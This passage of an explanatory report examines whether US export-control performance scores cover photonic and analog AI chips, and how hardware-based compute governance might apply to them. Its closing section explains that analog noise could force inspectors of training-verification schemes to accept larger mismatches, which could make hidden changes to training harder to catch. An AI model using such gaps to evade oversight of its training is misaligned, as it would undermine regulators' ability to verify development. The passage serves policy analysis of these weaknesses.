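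| Homodyne processor, all 25,600 tested units at top speed | 6,550 | 6 | 39,300 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 5,000 | 8 | 40,000 |

The EN100 is at the lower limit, but chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if the company doesn't design or market them for data centres. The homodyne processor's 64 transmitters could supply at most 262 TOPS, for a score of 1,572. Most of these chips would still fall into a less restrictive category, which started at 8 TOPS in 2022, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

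The thresholds of 4,800 and 1,600 come from the February 2025 text. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security still required exporters of the most restricted chips to state this score in licence applications.

### Whether the rules cover optical and analog chips

The 2025 text applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". The original version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), appears to have covered analog units in a separate paragraph. The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the four original paragraphs with a simpler text. The Bureau wanted to make the calculation easier, so it may not have meant to drop the reference to analog units.

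A purely analog chip now seems to fall outside 3A090. But nearly all these processors also contain digital logic, and the formula adds up the performance of "all processing units" on the circuit. The rule lists neural and in-memory processors as examples of controlled circuits, though both can be digital. On a broad reading, a single digital unit makes the optical or analog arithmetic count too. On a narrow reading, only the digital arithmetic counts, so a very fast optical processor with a small control chip could escape the rule. The Bureau doesn't appear to have said publicly which reading is correct.

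Two older export controls don't settle whether photonic accelerators are restricted. One uses adjusted peak performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a measure of floating-point calculations by digital computers. The other, 4A004, covers "optical computers" only if their logic elements are directly coupled optical devices. That description fits Bell Labs' 1990 machine much better than an optical multiplier that passes its results to electronics.

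Even if optical arithmetic counts, the score can be misleading. At just 2 bits, ACCEL's 4,600 TOPS would give a score of 9,200, almost twice the upper threshold, although the chip is built for simple image recognition. The formula also doesn't account for whether a user can change the weights, which largely determines what an optical chip can run.

### Oversight of AI computing

Export controls are one way to govern AI through hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is a good point of control because it can be detected and measured, governments can deny access to it, and only a few companies make the best chips. Competitive photonic processors would weaken the last advantage, because many more factories can make 45-nanometre chips than the most advanced ones. Photonic processors aren't currently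 competitive enough to do this.

Analog noise could also make it harder to check how a developer trained a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, so that inspectors can repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the snapshots. This is already difficult with digital chips because different types of GPU produce slightly different results. To correct for this, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposes recording how the original run rounded its numbers so that an auditor can round them the same way.

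Neither paper tests analog hardware, where the differences would be much larger. PACE's typical error is about 0.5% of its range, while rounding a 32-bit number changes it by less than one part in 10 million. A record of rounding decisions also can't reproduce random noise. Inspectors would probably have to accept larger mismatches, which could make it easier to hide a change to the training. So far the problem is mostly theoretical, because companies are designing these processors mainly to run finished models. Shen told reporters in July 2026 that optical computing was focused on running models rather than training them, according to 黄.
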